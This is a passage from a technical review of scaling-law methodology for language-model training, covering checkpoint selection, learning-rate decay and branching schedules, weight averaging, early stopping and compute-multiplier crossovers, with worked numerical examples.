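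The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of checkpoints. McLeish and colleagues picked five of their models that were similar in size and shape to five from Hoffmann and colleagues, and matched the token counts as closely as they could. Fitting the three-term law to only the selected data in each set lowered the Gemstones slope from 0.697 to 0.632 and raised the Hoffmann slope from 0.513 to 0.612.

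### The case for intermediate checkpoints

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, advise researchers to use intermediate checkpoints. They collected training losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families. Models in a family share an architecture and training text but differ in size. For each family, they fitted the three-term law to all but the largest models, then used it to predict the largest model's loss late in training. They measured the average error as a percentage of the true loss.

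Fits that included checkpoints from earlier in training gave better predictions than fits that used only the end of each run. Checkpoints from the beginning of training made predictions worse, because the loss there often spikes or rises. For two model families, OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15 per cent when the fit included every checkpoint, and fell to between 4 and 10 per cent when it excluded the first 10 billion tokens. Excluding fewer tokens gave noisier results, and excluding more made little difference.

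Intermediate checkpoints probably help partly because of how developers build published families. In Pythia and OPT, every size trained on about the same number of tokens, so a fit to the final checkpoints alone can't determine how the loss depends on tokens. Intermediate checkpoints add variation in training length. A scaling study that trains each size to several planned lengths already has that variation and would gain less from adding intermediate checkpoints.

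Choshen and colleagues aimed for an error of about 4 per cent (0.11 nats for a loss of 2.7 nats), which they regard as the best that a scaling law typically achieves, partly because models that differ only in random seed can differ by up to 3.5 per cent. In the *IMU-1* measurements described earlier, decay lowered the loss by only 2 per cent. A method with an error of 4 per cent can't detect an effect that small, so its success with intermediate checkpoints doesn't show that the schedule is harmless. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the schedule's effect was negligible, but they suggest that future formulas should include it and add that the mismatch might explain why the start of training fits badly.

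They argue that large errors can be tolerable, because a comparison between two candidates can still be right as long as their laws are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction. But Ajroldi and colleagues found that the drop in loss from decay depends on model size, learning rate and batch size, so candidates that differ in any of these may have different biases.

Their advice works well when a forecast can be off by several per cent, such as when a developer with one small run wants a rough idea of how well a much larger model will perform. For one model family, OLMo, Choshen and colleagues used checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter model and size constants taken from another study to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model within 1 per cent. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18 per cent.

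Undecayed checkpoints may be good enough for choosing a model size if they cover a wide range of token counts, but comparing two similar architectures still requires decayed ones. Combining finished short runs with unfinished long ones is the worst option, because the long runs would look worse than they should and the fitted law would underestimate the value of more tokens.

### How studies choose in practice

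Li and colleagues' survey found that papers select the data for their fits in many different ways. Ghorbani and colleagues took the median loss over the last 50,000 steps of their machine translation runs. Hilton and colleagues smoothed their reinforcement learning curves and left out early checkpoints. Porian and colleagues interpolated between the nearest checkpoints to estimate the loss at an exact compute budget. Other groups dropped their smallest models or the runs that had done badly. Each choice is reasonable, but papers that make different choices aren't measuring the same quantity.

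Li and colleagues also tested the choice of checkpoints on two collections of runs. One was their own, with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters trained on cosine schedules that lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. The other came from Porian and colleagues. Li's group fitted the three-term law to final checkpoints alone, to all checkpoints, and to all checkpoints after the first 10, 20 or 50 per cent of each run.

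Li and colleagues found that fits including intermediate checkpoints came closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' law and were sometimes more stable when other parts of the procedure changed. However, they call the effect unreliable and say it depends on other decisions. They judged fits by how closely they matched published laws, not by how well they predicted the loss of a larger model. In their own cosine runs, the intermediate checkpoints had higher learning rates than the final ones, and a fit that mixes the two can come close to a published law by coincidence.

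### Reading two runs at the same fraction

An undecayed comparison can still give the right ranking if both candidates' losses fall in the same way from that point to the end. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, proposed a formula that makes it possible to state this condition exactly. The loss after a fraction x of a run is

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) L_offset + Φ(x) L_end

L_end is the loss at the end of the run, which an ordinary scaling law predicts from compute. L_offset is a constant fitted to the loss curves. Φ(x) describes the shape of the curve. It equals 1 at the end of the run and is larger before that. x is measured from a point a few hundred steps into the run, because the earliest steps follow a different pattern.

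Moving L_offset to the other side makes the formula easier to read:

L(x) − L_offset = Φ(x) (L_end − L_offset)

At any fraction of the run, the gap between the loss and L_offset is a fixed multiple, Φ, of the final gap. If L_offset is 1.5 and the final loss is 2.5, then Φ = 1.2 means the loss is 2.7 at that point.

Bu and colleagues tested the formula on language models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters and used it to predict the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model, with an error within 0.5 per cent throughout. They then applied it to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active per token. They took the final loss from a scaling law Microsoft had published, and fitted Φ to smaller models from the same series and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints. Their predictions for the remaining checkpoints were off by 0.34 per cent on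 average and by at most 0.68 per cent.

Under the formula, losses read at the same fraction of every run, such as halfway, follow a scaling law with the same exponent as the final losses but a different floor and constant in front. Fits to undecayed losses could therefore give the right exponent but the wrong final loss, as long as every loss comes from the same fraction of its run.

#### When the ranking holds

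Suppose two candidates, A and B, have final losses E_A and E_B. If they share Φ and L_offset, subtracting one formula from the other cancels the offset:

L_A(x) − L_B(x) = Φ(x) (E_A − E_B)

Since Φ(x) is positive, the candidate with the lower loss at fraction x also has the lower loss at the end. Φ(x) is above 1 before the end, so the gap between the candidates is slightly larger in the middle of the run. Under these conditions, researchers could stop both runs early and still choose the better candidate.

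If Φ differs, the ranking can reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models have an offset of 1.5, and that A finishes at 2.50 and B at 2.52. At some fraction of the run, Φ is 1.10 for A and 1.06 for B. Then

L_A = 1.5 + 1.10 × 1.00 = 2.600

L_B = 1.5 + 1.06 × 1.02 = 2.581

B leads by 0.019 at this point but loses by 0.020 at the end. In general, A looks worse whenever

Φ_A / Φ_B > (E_B − L_offset) / (E_A − L_offset)

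In this example the right-hand side is 1.02, so the two values of Φ need to differ by only just over 2 per cent. Differences in the offset matter much less near the end of a run. If both models had Φ = 1.10, B's offset would have to exceed A's by more than 0.22 to hide a final lead of 0.02.

Φ can differ even within one architecture, as in the eleven ArchSpace runs from the first section, where the leader before the decay finished last. Bu and colleagues' formula for Φ accounts for this. It includes a term proportional to the current learning rate, with a coefficient that grows with the squares of the peak rate and the gradients' size. A candidate with a higher peak rate or larger gradients will therefore have a larger Φ until its learning rate comes down.

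The formula has been tested mainly within families of similar models. Bu and colleagues found one shared curve for models with very different width-to-depth ratios, which suggests that such models could be safely compared at an early checkpoint. They note that this assumes the models share a learning-rate coefficient, and that the curves may not match if they don't. Each of their fits covers one training dataset and one architecture, so their results don't show whether two datasets, or a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, have the same Φ.

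Φ also depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. According to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, the best ratio is several times higher for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one. If each architecture uses its own best ratio, there is no reason to expect both to follow the same curve.

Small proxy runs are a further problem, because Bu and colleagues recommend models of at least 2 billion parameters for training at 20 tokens per parameter, and many proxy runs use smaller models. They also fitted the formula to a public collection of runs with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and 100 tokens per parameter. On one training dataset, the average error ranged from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, depending on the validation text, and the largest error was almost 7 per cent. At a loss of 2.5, an error of 1 per cent is 0.025 nats, which is more than the gap between A and B in the example.

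Even when all the conditions hold, the result applies only to runs with the same planned length, compared at the same fraction of that length. Runs with different planned lengths, such as Clark and colleagues' three schedule lengths, are at different values of x when they reach the same token count. An early checkpoint also predicts the ranking only at the end of those runs. If the candidates' ranking reverses at a larger budget, a checkpoint from a shorter run will not show it.

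### Best or last when the data repeat

When a run repeats its data, the validation loss can start to rise while the training loss keeps falling, because the model is memorising its training examples. The last checkpoint may then be much worse than the best one. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint from just before the validation loss rises. Researchers who use early stopping usually assume that the planned length of the run doesn't matter.

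*How to scale your HEP ML models* tests this on the same physics network as before, which takes sprays of debris called jets as input. The runs are planned for different numbers of passes over a fixed set of unique jets, with the learning rate, batch size and cosine decay matched to the planned length. The paper records the lowest validation loss of each run.

The validation loss began to rise when the training loss fell below what the same model would reach on the same number of fresh jets. The paper's explanation is that a well-tuned run on fresh data already reaches the lowest training loss possible without memorising, so any lower loss must come from memorising. The best run's training loss met this level at about the end of its schedule, so that run hardly needed early stopping.

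Runs planned for more passes crossed the level while their learning rate was still high. For example, if a run planned for 20 passes has its lowest validation loss after 8, its learning rate at that point is still about three quarters of its peak under the paper's schedule. Its best checkpoint therefore has the excess loss that comes from not decaying the learning rate. The run's learning rate and batch size are also wrong for 8 passes, because the researchers chose them for 20.

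The paper describes these effects by adding a penalty to the three-term law:

L = L_fresh(N, U × n_eff) + δ (ln(n / n_eff))^p

U is the number of unique jets, n is the planned number of passes, and n_eff is the equivalent number of passes if every pass used fresh data. L_fresh is the loss from one pass over that much fresh data, and δ and p are fitted constants. As n increases, n_eff levels off at a limit that depends on the amount of unique data per parameter.

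For a model with 31.5 million parameters, the published constants put this limit at about 5 passes for 10 million unique jets, 10 for 100 million and 50 for a billion. The best planned length grew more slowly, from 5 passes on 10 million jets to 17 on a billion. These numbers come from runs with one fixed weight decay, which could affect the results, according to the paper. Mohri and colleagues, who tuned weight decay for each model, found that the last checkpoint was almost always the best. Strong regularisation may delay the point at which the last checkpoint stops being the best, although the two studies also differ in models and data.

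Candidate models can memorise at different speeds, so the choice of checkpoint can affect their ranking. Diffusion language models, for instance, might take more passes to memorise a text than models that always predict the next word, because different words are hidden on each pass. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a model that memorises quickly with one that memorises slowly.

| | Last checkpoint of a 20-pass run | Best checkpoint of the same run | Final loss when planned for its best length |
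|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, memorises quickly | 3.20 | 2.95 (pass 6) | 2.88 (6 passes) |
| Model B, memorises slowly | 2.94 | 2.93 (pass 18) | 2.92 (18 passes) |

Comparing the last checkpoints makes B look far better than A. Early stopping removes most of the gap, but B stays ahead because A's best checkpoint comes early in a schedule that was much too long for it. When each model has a schedule that suits it, A performs better than B and uses a third as many passes over the data. A fair comparison on repeated data therefore requires training each model with several planned schedule lengths, since choosing a checkpoint from one long run is not enough.

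Early stopping can also complicate comparisons between model sizes. In the jet experiments, on a fixed set of jets, the lowest validation loss across all planned lengths fell, rose and then fell again as models grew. This bump moved to larger models as the number of unique jets increased, and it flattened out beyond about 100 million jets. A larger dataset could therefore reverse the ranking of two model sizes on either side of the bump, even if the researchers plan every run well and keep its best checkpoint.

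## One long run with several short decays

Fitting a scaling law to losses measured after learning-rate decay normally takes one run for every combination of model size and token budget, because a cosine schedule suits only the length it was planned for. With a constant-then-decay schedule, a run planned for 10 billion tokens has the same learning rate as one planned for 80 billion until the shorter run begins its decay. A team can therefore train the shared part once for each model size and add a short decay for each budget.

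### The procedure and its cost

For each model size, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train one model at a constant learning rate after a short warmup. This run is the trunk.
2. Save a checkpoint before each token budget, leaving room for the decay. The checkpoint must include the optimiser's running averages as well as the model's parameters.
3. From each checkpoint, start a branch that lowers the learning rate to its final value exactly when the budget runs out.
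4. Record the loss only at the end of each branch, and continue the trunk from the undecayed checkpoint.

The table works this out for four budgets, in billions of tokens, with a decay over the last 20 per cent.

| Token budget | Trunk checkpoint | Tokens in the branch | Tokens in a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
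| Total | 64 | 30 | 150 |

The trunk can stop at 64 billion tokens, so branching uses 64 + 30 = 94 billion tokens instead of 150 billion. In general, the cost is

(1 − f) × D_max + f × (sum of all the budgets)

where f is the fraction of each run spent on the decay and D_max is the largest budget. For ten budgets from 10 to 100 billion tokens, the sum is 550 billion, and branching uses 80 + 110 = 190 billion. Closely spaced budgets save the most. If each budget is twice the last, the separate runs add up to less than twice the largest one, so branching with a 20 per cent decay always saves less than 40 per cent.

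Wen and colleagues proposed continuing from the end of each decay instead of returning to the trunk, so that the decay tokens also count towards the next budget. They tested this on models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters with budgets of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. The losses were comparable to those of separately tuned cosine runs and lower than those of ordinary branching at the same compute. A drawback for scaling studies is that the loss at 200 billion tokens then depends on where the earlier decays fell.

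### Tests against cosine schedules

Much of the evidence for branching comes from the SlimPajama study, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, by Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues. The close match with cosine on their 210-million-parameter model held at several run lengths. They swept the peak learning rate for both schedules, so the cosine baseline was properly tuned.

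The constant-then-decay schedule worked best with a peak learning rate about half the best peak for cosine. This is roughly the ratio that would give both schedules the same summed learning rate, because a cosine that ends at a tenth of its peak averages 55 per cent of the peak, while a constant rate with a 20 per cent decay averages 90 per cent. A team that reused its cosine peak for a trunk would therefore train it at about twice the best rate.

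Hägele and colleagues then varied the length of the decay. With a 124-million-parameter model, the final loss beat cosine's once the decay took somewhere between 10 and 20 per cent of the steps, and longer decays added little. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay of only 10,000 steps, or 5 per cent, almost matched cosine. The absolute number of decay steps may therefore matter more than their share of the run. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this in theory, showing that for one class of simplified problems the best decay fraction shrinks as a power of the run length. The 200,000-step run is imperfect evidence because it used about 20 billion tokens from a 6-billion-token text, passing through the data more than three times.

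The shape of the decay also made a difference. If u is the fraction of the decay completed, the best shape they found sets the learning rate to

(1 − √u) × peak

A quarter of the way through, a 1 − √u decay has reached half the peak learning rate, while a linear decay is still at three quarters. The 1 − √u decay consistently beat the linear one, and by more in longer runs.

Some of the same researchers later found no special advantage in the square root. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, they trained nine models for each decay shape from one checkpoint, each with the data in a different order. A straight line starting at 70 per cent of the peak rate did as well as 1 − √u, or slightly better. Shapes that kept the rate high for longer gave models that differed more from one another but had a better average, and the two best shapes balanced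 these effects.

The checks on larger models were narrower. A 1-billion-parameter model scored about the same on standard benchmarks with either schedule, at both 100 billion and 460 billion training tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web collection. An 8-billion-parameter model also reached matching losses, but it was trained on only 12 billion tokens, or 1.5 per parameter, so that run is better evidence of stability than of final quality.

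Hägele and colleagues ran a scaling-law trial with eight models of 33 million to 360 million parameters, each trained at three budgets of roughly 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. They trained 24 separate cosine runs, then repeated the experiment with eight long runs, one per model, and three linear decays from each. The two methods reached nearly the same loss for almost every combination of model and budget. A smaller repeat on OpenWebText2 gave the same result.

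They estimated a saving of about half the compute, although the run lengths they list imply closer to 45 per cent. They also estimated that the Chinchilla study would have needed 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³, assuming four budgets per model size and 10 per cent decays. The trial compared individual losses rather than fitted exponents, but losses this close should give similar fits.

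### What decay does to benchmark scores

Developers usually care about benchmark scores as well as loss, and decay affects the two differently. In the 100-billion-token run, scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, rose noticeably when the decay began at 80 billion tokens, but the score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, showed no clear gain. Undecayed checkpoints could therefore understate one candidate's score more than another's if the candidates are strong on different tests.

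The final learning rate also affected the 1-billion-parameter model's average score over eight benchmarks, which was slightly lower when the cosine ended at zero. The table gives this average and three of the model's scores.

| Benchmark | Cosine to a tenth | Cosine to zero | Linear decay, last 20% | 1 − √u decay, last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | 46.26 | 45.88 | 46.20 | 46.23 |
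| MMLU | 30.21 | 30.70 | 30.71 | 30.84 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.40 | 33.80 | 35.80 | 36.00 |
| Winogrande | 54.00 | 52.70 | 52.70 | 52.30 |

Hägele and colleagues suspect that the cosine to zero stops improving too early. The two short decays also end at zero but score almost the same as the cosine to a tenth, so the final rate alone can't explain the drop. The cosine to zero spends the last 20 per cent of the run below a tenth of its peak rate, compared with only 2 per cent for a linear decay over the last fifth and about 4 per cent for the 1 − √u shape.

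The drop may also be noise. Hägele and colleagues limited the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.5 points and the average of eight has one of about 0.5. The gap between the two cosine schedules is 0.38 points, and each score comes from one training run. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply. Most of the drop came from OpenBookQA and Winogrande, while scores rose on MMLU and on ARC, another set of science questions.

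### Later uses of the method

Researchers have since used branching both to collect losses at many budgets and to check conclusions reached at a constant learning rate. The Gemstones decays described in the previous section branched from trunks in this way. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 106 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint at 90 per cent of each of six budgets and decayed the learning rate from there. The branches performed comparably to cosine runs tuned separately for each budget.

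*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* uses branches with 5,000-step decays to test whether decay changes the ranking of warmup lengths for a 100-million-parameter model. Decay mostly preserved the order, but it favoured longer warmups at intermediate checkpoints and higher peak learning rates. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* reports its main results at a constant learning rate, then repeats the experiments with a cosine decay to rule out the schedule as a cause.

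*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) studies models that continue training on longer documents. It leaves out the decay branches and takes several budgets from one constant-rate run, instead of training with a linear decay for each. A law fitted to smaller models predicted the whole trajectory of a larger one, up to about 100 billion tokens, more than eight times the largest budget in the fit. The same formula worked with decayed runs. This supports its form but doesn't establish that the two protocols would rank candidates the same way. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) instead reduces compute by using a predictive model to decide which runs to stop early.

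Some developers have used similar schedules for their largest models. *ScheduleFree+*, by Aaron Defazio of Meta, gives DeepSeek and the Kimi models as examples.

### What the trunk fixes in advance

A comparison that uses branching also has to hold the length and shape of the decay constant. Even that may not be enough when the candidates differ in size, architecture or optimiser. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a survey of the last phases of training, note that the best duration and shape of the decay vary with all three. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* reports that changing the optimiser's settings during the decay can alter the final loss about as much as changing the decay's shape.

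A trunk also has one peak learning rate for all its budgets, although the best rate falls as the budget grows. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured this on a 208-million-parameter model with budgets of 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens. The best rate fell as D^(−0.32), where D is the token budget, the same exponent that Bjorck and colleagues found with a different optimiser. By that rule, the best rate for 80 billion tokens is about half the best rate for 10 billion. A trunk rate halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale would be wrong by a factor of 1.4 at each end. Bjorck and colleagues found that halving the best rate raised the loss by 0.006, which suggests that this smaller error would raise it by 0.001 or 0.002.

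The penalty can be larger when a trunk runs well past the length it was tuned for. Schaipp and colleagues tuned the learning rate for 50,000-step runs on models of 124 million and 210 million parameters, then extended training to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. Under their convex theory, the rate after step 40,000 should fall to 52.5 per cent of its original value for the shorter extension and 37.5 per cent for the longer one. These cuts are deeper than the square-root rule gives for a whole run because they apply only to the later part.

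The reduced rates gave a final loss about 0.01 lower than the original rate did. Matching that loss at the original rate would have taken 6 to 7 per cent more training. A difference of 0.01 could hide a real gap between two close candidates, or create a false one if only one candidate's rate suits the longer budgets.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) likewise observes that a trunk isn't fully independent of the token budget. It adds that one optimiser may tolerate a high learning rate and lead on the trunk while another gains more from the decay. Researchers can avoid the shared rate by training separate runs, which takes more compute. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* did this in a sweep of 50 runs, each with a complete warmup, constant phase and decay, and searched for good training settings at every budget.

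Even a well-chosen trunk doesn't quite reach the best loss for its budget. Defazio found that a tuned linear decay over the whole run consistently beat the constant-then-decay schedule, in line with the gap of about 0.0125 that Schaipp and colleagues had measured between the two. Branching therefore works well for ranking candidates with the same short decay, but it gives a slightly pessimistic forecast for a developer who plans to use a full linear decay.

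### Averaging the weights instead

Weight averaging approximates the effect of a decay without further training, so it could give a usable model at any point on the trunk and remove the need for branches. Training would then use only as many tokens as the longest run, which is 80 billion for the four budgets above and 100 billion for the ten.

Hägele and colleagues averaged the 210-million-parameter model's weights over windows of 500 steps and found that windows of up to 2,500 steps worked best. Averaging lowered the loss a great deal, but not as much as a decay did, and this held across the models in their scaling trial. Averaged checkpoints from the middle of a long cosine run also came close to the losses of shorter, matched runs, so averaging could partly correct a study that has only overlong schedules.

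Meterez and colleagues got closer by averaging weights over a window that grows with the run. Recent weights count most, with a half-life of about 4 per cent of the steps so far. At step 100,000, weights from 4,000 steps earlier count half as much as the newest ones. They chose the training settings by the loss at four times the Chinchilla budget of 20 tokens per parameter, then kept training without changing them. For the 150-million-parameter model, the loss of the averaged weights stayed within 0.0051 of that of separately tuned cosine runs up to 32 times the Chinchilla budget. A 300-million-parameter model beat the cosine runs at every tested budget from 4 to 16 times Chinchilla.

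Results were worse at small budgets. The 5,000-step warmup may have contributed, since it took up about 40 per cent of the shortest run. With very large batches, where there is less noise to remove, the averaged constant-rate run generally beat cosine beyond the shortest budget. The largest model had only 300 million parameters, and Meterez and colleagues used no weight decay, so the gap may differ in ordinary large-scale training. Averaging also takes memory, since one extra copy of an 8-billion-parameter model needs more than 16 gigabytes.

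Developers sometimes also average the final models from several decays. For the open model OLMo 2, the team repeated the last phase of training with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting models. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* found that averaging the models from four decays on separate parts of the data beat any one of them, but a single run with the same total number of steps did better.

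### Training without a schedule

Schedule-free optimisers make the average part of training itself. The method tracks two sets of weights: z, which moves at a constant rate, and x, the average of all past values of z. At step t, it computes the gradient at a mixture y of the two:

y = wx + (1 − w)z

z_new = z − η × (gradient at y)

x_new = (t × x + z_new)/(t + 1)

The mixing weight w is typically about 0.9, and researchers evaluate the model x. Each new value of z moves x by a smaller fraction as t grows, which has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate.

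In principle, researchers could read a loss for every budget from one such run, but the results depend strongly on the settings. Hägele and colleagues tried two choices of momentum settings, which include w. With one, the loss rose towards the end of training. The other performed well, but the decayed runs still matched or beat it.

*Through the River* started a short decay from each checkpoint of a schedule-free run, using a 124-million-parameter model, to test how much further the loss could fall. The decay barely lowered the loss with w = 0.95, but lowered it sharply with w at 0.1 or 0.5. A few short decays could therefore show whether a schedule-free run is badly set up. Even when the decay barely lowers the loss, a different optimiser with a decay might still do better.

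*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) measured that kind of gap on models of 125 million and 772 million parameters. Schedule-free AdamW did worse than tuned AdamW with a cosine schedule. A schedule-free form of NorMuon, a variant of Muon, matched tuned AdamW but finished 0.025 to 0.036 nats behind NorMuon with a cosine schedule. A gap of that size would often be enough to change the ranking in the frontier comparisons described earlier.

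The strongest results for schedule-free training come from very long runs. Defazio's ScheduleFree+ reached the same loss as a linear decay with 31 per cent less training on a 120-million-parameter model that saw about 1,000 tokens per parameter. At 20 and 100 tokens per parameter, where most scaling studies work, it had no clear advantage over a tuned linear decay, although it beat constant-then-decay at every model size tested. The settings for the longest runs raise w gradually over the planned length of training, so the method again depends partly on the token budget. A simpler version with a fixed w still beat the scheduled runs at those lengths.

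## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Every comparison of two candidates holds something equal, such as training tokens, operations, hardware time or the loss that both must reach. Which candidate wins can depend on what is held equal, even when every run has a matched schedule and good settings.

### What to hold equal

McLeish and colleagues plotted the losses of their 22 Gemstones models against both operations and GPU-hours. Deep models, which have many layers for their width, reached a given loss with fewer operations, but wider models reached it in fewer GPU-hours. Among three models of about 1 billion parameters, with 8, 18 and 36 layers, benchmark accuracy rose with depth at roughly equal compute, but the deep models took much longer to train.

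They attribute the reversal mainly to their training set-up, which split each layer across processors but never placed different layers on different processors. Wide layers are easier to split. A group with other hardware could rank the same models differently. It could check this with little compute by running each shape for a handful of steps, substituting its own step times in the published data and refitting.

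The jet-tagging study compared its network with and without the four auxiliary tasks. For networks of the same size trained on the same number of jets, the auxiliary tasks lowered the loss on the main task of classifying jets. They also raised the training time by 38 per cent, from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet, so the gain was smaller at equal GPU-hours.

Both of those comparisons fixed the model size. *How to scale your HEP ML models* then gave each version its own best model size and number of jets at every compute budget, and the version with auxiliary tasks had the lower loss throughout the range. Its best settings also had a larger model and fewer jets, so no single model size or number of jets would have suited both versions. Compute here is the 6ND estimate, which may miss some of the extra 38 per cent in time, so the frontiers could lie closer together if drawn against GPU-hours.

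Hardware time also depends on software. When the physicists compiled their training code, they could train the same model for 1.7 times as many steps per GPU-hour, with the same loss at each step. A team that optimises the code for its baseline but not its new design would make the new design appear to need 1.7 times as much GPU time.

Operation counts suit claims about a design because they carry over from one machine to another. GPU-hours suit decisions about what to train on a particular cluster, and token counts suit projects that are short of data. Reporting two of these measures takes little extra work because the same runs supply both.

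### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

A gap in loss is hard to interpret, because gaining 0.02 nats may take little extra compute at a small budget and a great deal at a large one. Researchers therefore often convert the gap into a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the baseline needs to reach the candidate's loss. On a plot of loss against compute, the multiplier corresponds to the horizontal distance between the two curves.

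Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, fit a curve to each architecture's frontier:

L(C) = E + A (C/C₀)^(−γ)

C₀ is a chosen reference budget. Solving for C gives the compute at which the architecture reaches a loss ℓ:

C(ℓ) = C₀ × (A/(ℓ − E))^(1/γ)

The multiplier is C(ℓ) for the baseline divided by C(ℓ) for the candidate.

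Some of the tested designs grow deeper during training by passing the text through the middle layers more times later in the run. With separate weights for each pass, their multiplier over a standard transformer was 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹. A simpler change, which normalises the signal between blocks and adds back an earlier signal, gave 1.25 at 10²⁰. Each architecture had its own training recipe, so poor tuning is an unlikely cause of the differences.

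The gains grew with compute, and the fit projects a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. A 7.4-billion-parameter run with eight times the compute of any run in the fit landed on the predicted curve. This supports the multiplier of 1.8 at that budget, but the projection of 2.7 is for a budget 8,000 times larger.

The same model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a set of benchmarks, with about 20 times less compute. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.8, because it comes from benchmark scores and the 1.8 comes from loss. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, and much of the reduction probably comes from better data and training recipes since then. Measuring the effect of the new design alone requires a baseline retrained under the same conditions.

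A team can also estimate a compute multiplier by interpolating between the baseline's measured points, without fitting a formula. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data and measured the models' loss on medical text. They joined the unfiltered models' losses with straight lines on logarithmic axes and found the compute at which an unfiltered model would match each filtered one. Removing individual medical tokens left a 1.8-billion-parameter model with the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

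The baselines had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. If training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, the baselines' compute spans a factor of about 870. The 7,000 figure therefore probably relies on extrapolating the line below the smallest baseline, so its exact value is less certain than the direction.

With a small scaling exponent, slight differences in loss produce large differences in the compute multiplier. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.1), lowering it by 1 per cent takes about 10 per cent more compute, and lowering it by 5 per cent takes 67 per cent more. A 1 per cent error in measuring that loss therefore causes an error of about 10 per cent in the multiplier.

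### The arithmetic of a crossover

Suppose that a laboratory compares two designs in a pilot. Let x be compute relative to the pilot, and let the excess loss, the part above the floor, be 2.0 × x^(−0.10) for design A and 1.9 × x^(−0.09) for design B. These are invented numbers. B is ahead in the pilot, but A improves faster. They are equal when

x^(0.10 − 0.09) = 2.0/1.9

so x = (2.0/1.9)^(1/0.01) = (2.0/1.9)^100, or about 170. If B's exponent were 0.095, the power would be 200 and the crossover would move to about 28,500. With an exponent of 0.08 for B, it would come at 13.

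| Compute relative to pilot | A | B, exponent 0.09 | B, exponent 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.900 | 1.900 |
| 10 | 1.589 | 1.544 | 1.527 |
| 100 | 1.262 | 1.255 | 1.227 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.020 | 0.986 |
| 10,000 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.792 |

The pilot alone isn't enough to distinguish the last two columns, although they lead to opposite choices for a run 1,000 times larger. With an exponent of 0.09, B's compute multiplier over A is 1.77 in the pilot, 1.06 at 100 times the pilot's budget and 0.82 at 1,000 times. Anyone who quotes a single multiplier should state the budget it applies to.

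A second, larger pilot helps, but the crossover remains uncertain. Suppose each measured loss has a random error of 0.005 and the laboratory estimates both exponents from runs at x = 1 and x = 10. The estimated gap between the exponents then has a standard error of about 0.0025. With the constants fixed at 2.0 and 1.9, moving the gap by one standard error either way puts the crossover anywhere from 60 to 930.

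Researchers also have to estimate the floor, which adds more uncertainty. *How to scale your HEP ML models* tested this on an artificial problem with a known floor of 0.010. The frontier followed a clean power law for most of its length and bent only when it had almost reached the floor. Fitting the three-term law to all the runs gave a floor about 10 per cent too high and missed the frontier in between. The paper recommends fitting the frontier directly, which avoids one source of bias, but researchers still can't tell from a straight stretch where the frontier will bend.

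### Crossovers in real experiments

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, calls this reversal a "scaling law crossover" and gives three examples from language models. The first compares a learning rate that is the same for every model with one that is lowered in proportion to width. The two performed almost identically up to a width of 1,024. Beyond that, the constant rate did worse by a growing margin.

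The second example compared weight-decay rules. One design used μP, the method for carrying a learning rate from narrow to wide models, with a constant weight decay tuned at a width of 512. The other lowered both the learning rate and the weight decay as width increased. The μP design performed better at small scale but worse at large scale. Xiao says the likely reason is that μP assumes the same number of training steps at every width, whereas the larger models here trained for more steps.

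The third case has no known cause. Xiao combined several changes, including a different activation function, a larger weight decay and a step that rescales the gradients. Together, these changes improved small models and made them less sensitive to the learning rate, but the new design fell behind the baseline at 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Xiao asks whether the learning-rate rule, found for the baseline, should have changed with the new design. If so, shared settings would have caused this reversal too, as in the invented example with a shared learning rate.

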